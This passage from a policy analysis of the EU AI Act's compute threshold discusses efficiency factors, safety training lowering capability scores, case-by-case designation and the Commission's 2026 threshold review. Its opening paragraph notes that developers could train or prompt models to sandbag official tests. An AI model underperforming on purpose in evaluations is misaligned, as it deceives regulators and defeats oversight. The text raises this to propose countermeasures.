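If a higher score brought more duties, some developers would have a reason to do badly on the official test. Erben and colleagues warn that developers can train or prompt a model to underperform, known as sandbagging, and that the model a regulator tests may differ from the one on sale. Companies also have a commercial reason to publish high scores, but they could report strong results on the tests their customers follow and weak ones on the regulator's. Using a varied set of tests and letting the regulator choose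 the questions would each make this harder.

Safety training raises a similar problem because it can lower a model's capability score, which would produce a factor below 1. If a provider's refusal training resulted in a factor of 0.4, a raw count of 2 × 10^25 would become 8 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold. That would conflict with the Commission's position that safeguards do not take a model out of the systemic-risk class. Someone who removed the safeguards might also recover the lost capability. A legal factor would therefore need a minimum of 1 so that safety training could never reduce the count.

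An uncertain factor also makes it hard for a provider to know whether it is complying with the law. The systemic-risk duties begin when the model meets the condition, and they continue while the Commission considers any objection. A provider that estimated its factor at 5 and later learned that it was 20 would have been in breach from the start. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission allows a 30% margin of error for raw compute to cover ordinary uncertainty in estimates, but a margin wide enough to cover a fourfold difference would leave a wide range of models whose status nobody could determine.

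### What raw counts miss

The argument for efficiency factors is that training compute alone can understate a model's capability. If fine-tuning makes a model trained with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP as capable as one trained with 3 × 10^25, misuse of either could do similar damage, but only the second is presumed to pose systemic risk. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argues that a compute threshold encourages providers to optimise their models to stay below it without necessarily making them less dangerous. California's governor raised a related objection in his veto of SB 1047, asking whether a law should depend on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks.

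A precise operation count does not answer this objection, because even an exact count can omit the improvement that matters. In the example, adding the fine-tuning compute raises the total by only 1%.

The AI Act instead lets the Commission assess performance case by case when it designates a model below the threshold, sometimes after an alert from a scientific panel, and when a provider above the threshold contests the presumption. The Commission can consider many tests along with the model's design, data and use of tools, without having to turn them into a single multiplier.

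Designation is slower than a threshold. The systemic-risk duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, so a capable model could be on sale for months without them. The Commission also has to find the model and build a case, whereas a provider that crosses 10^25 has to report itself.

Efficiency factors could help the Commission decide which models to assess. It could ask for benchmark results from every provider whose model used between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and assess any model that performed like those above the threshold. The example model would be in that group whether its factor was 5 or 20. The provider would have no extra duties until the Commission had assessed the model, so an error in the factor would at worst lead to an unnecessary assessment or a missed one. Smaller models with very large efficiency gains could still be missed.

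### Amending the threshold for every model

Under Article 51(3), the Commission accounts for efficiency by amending the threshold itself through a delegated act, a measure that changes limited parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. Each provider can still calculate its compute in the usual way.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the Article contains no formula for the adjustment. Even the direction depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to capture every model above a fixed level of capability has to fall as methods improve, while one meant to capture the most advanced models of the day has to rise as developers use more compute.

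These aims lead to very different thresholds. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a threshold tied to a fixed level of capability would fall from 10^25 to about 4.6 × 10^22 in three years, below the level for general-purpose models. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a threshold that kept pace with the frontier would rise to between 6.4 × 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^27 in three years, more than ten thousand times the fixed-capability threshold.

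The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities favours the second aim, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones, and the Commission says that this does not refer to a fixed level. With a relative definition, efficiency gains that every developer shares make no difference. If C is a model's raw compute and k its efficiency factor, its effective compute relative to the leading model is

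(k × C) / (k_lead × C_lead)

When a developer's methods are as good as the leader's, k and k_lead cancel, and the ratio of raw compute is enough. That ratio gives the wrong result only when the developer's methods are much better or worse, and designation and rebuttal exist for such cases.

More efficient hardware makes operations cheaper but does not change how much a model gains from each one. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the same money buys about 1.35 times as many operations each year. At that rate, a $7 million run would cost about $2.8 million after three years. More companies could then cross an unchanged threshold while still far from the frontier.

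Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP to capture roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They write that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but that society may have adapted to capabilities that were once dangerous, and that a regulator can assess only a limited number of models. In their view, lowering the threshold should be a last resort because it would cover many older models. They would rather the regulator use other powers against a smaller model that proves dangerous.

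They considered tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. The threshold would then adjust automatically, but other developers would find it harder to plan, and a leading company could influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose a run. They prefer continuous assessment by an expert body, with reviews twice a year. Frontier compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so it roughly doubles between reviews, and each new threshold would have to allow for that growth. They also suggest publishing projected ranges in advance, because a training run typically takes two to six months and a developer needs to know which threshold will apply when it finishes.

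A common threshold still depends on uncertain estimates, including the estimate of yearly efficiency gains. But the Commission can consult experts, choose one figure and announce it in advance. If each model had its own efficiency factor, every provider would have to settle the same scientific dispute for its own model.

### The EU's review

By early 2026, the Commission had made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relays a report by the news service MLex. The note gave lower priority to energy reporting and to the criteria for systemic risk, and it was unclear whether these could still be adopted in 2026.

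*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi dated the figure to 2023 and expected tens of models to pass it in the following months. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, while forecasts by Erben and colleagues for dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000.

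In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the regulation postponed duties for high-risk AI systems but did not suspend or defer those for general-purpose models. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August.

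The Commission's priorities also affect the alternatives to a raw count of operations. Clearer criteria for systemic risk would make it easier to designate a capable model below the threshold, and standard energy reporting would give regulators another way to check compute figures. If both are delayed, enforcement will depend more on providers' own operation counts and on a threshold chosen in 2023.
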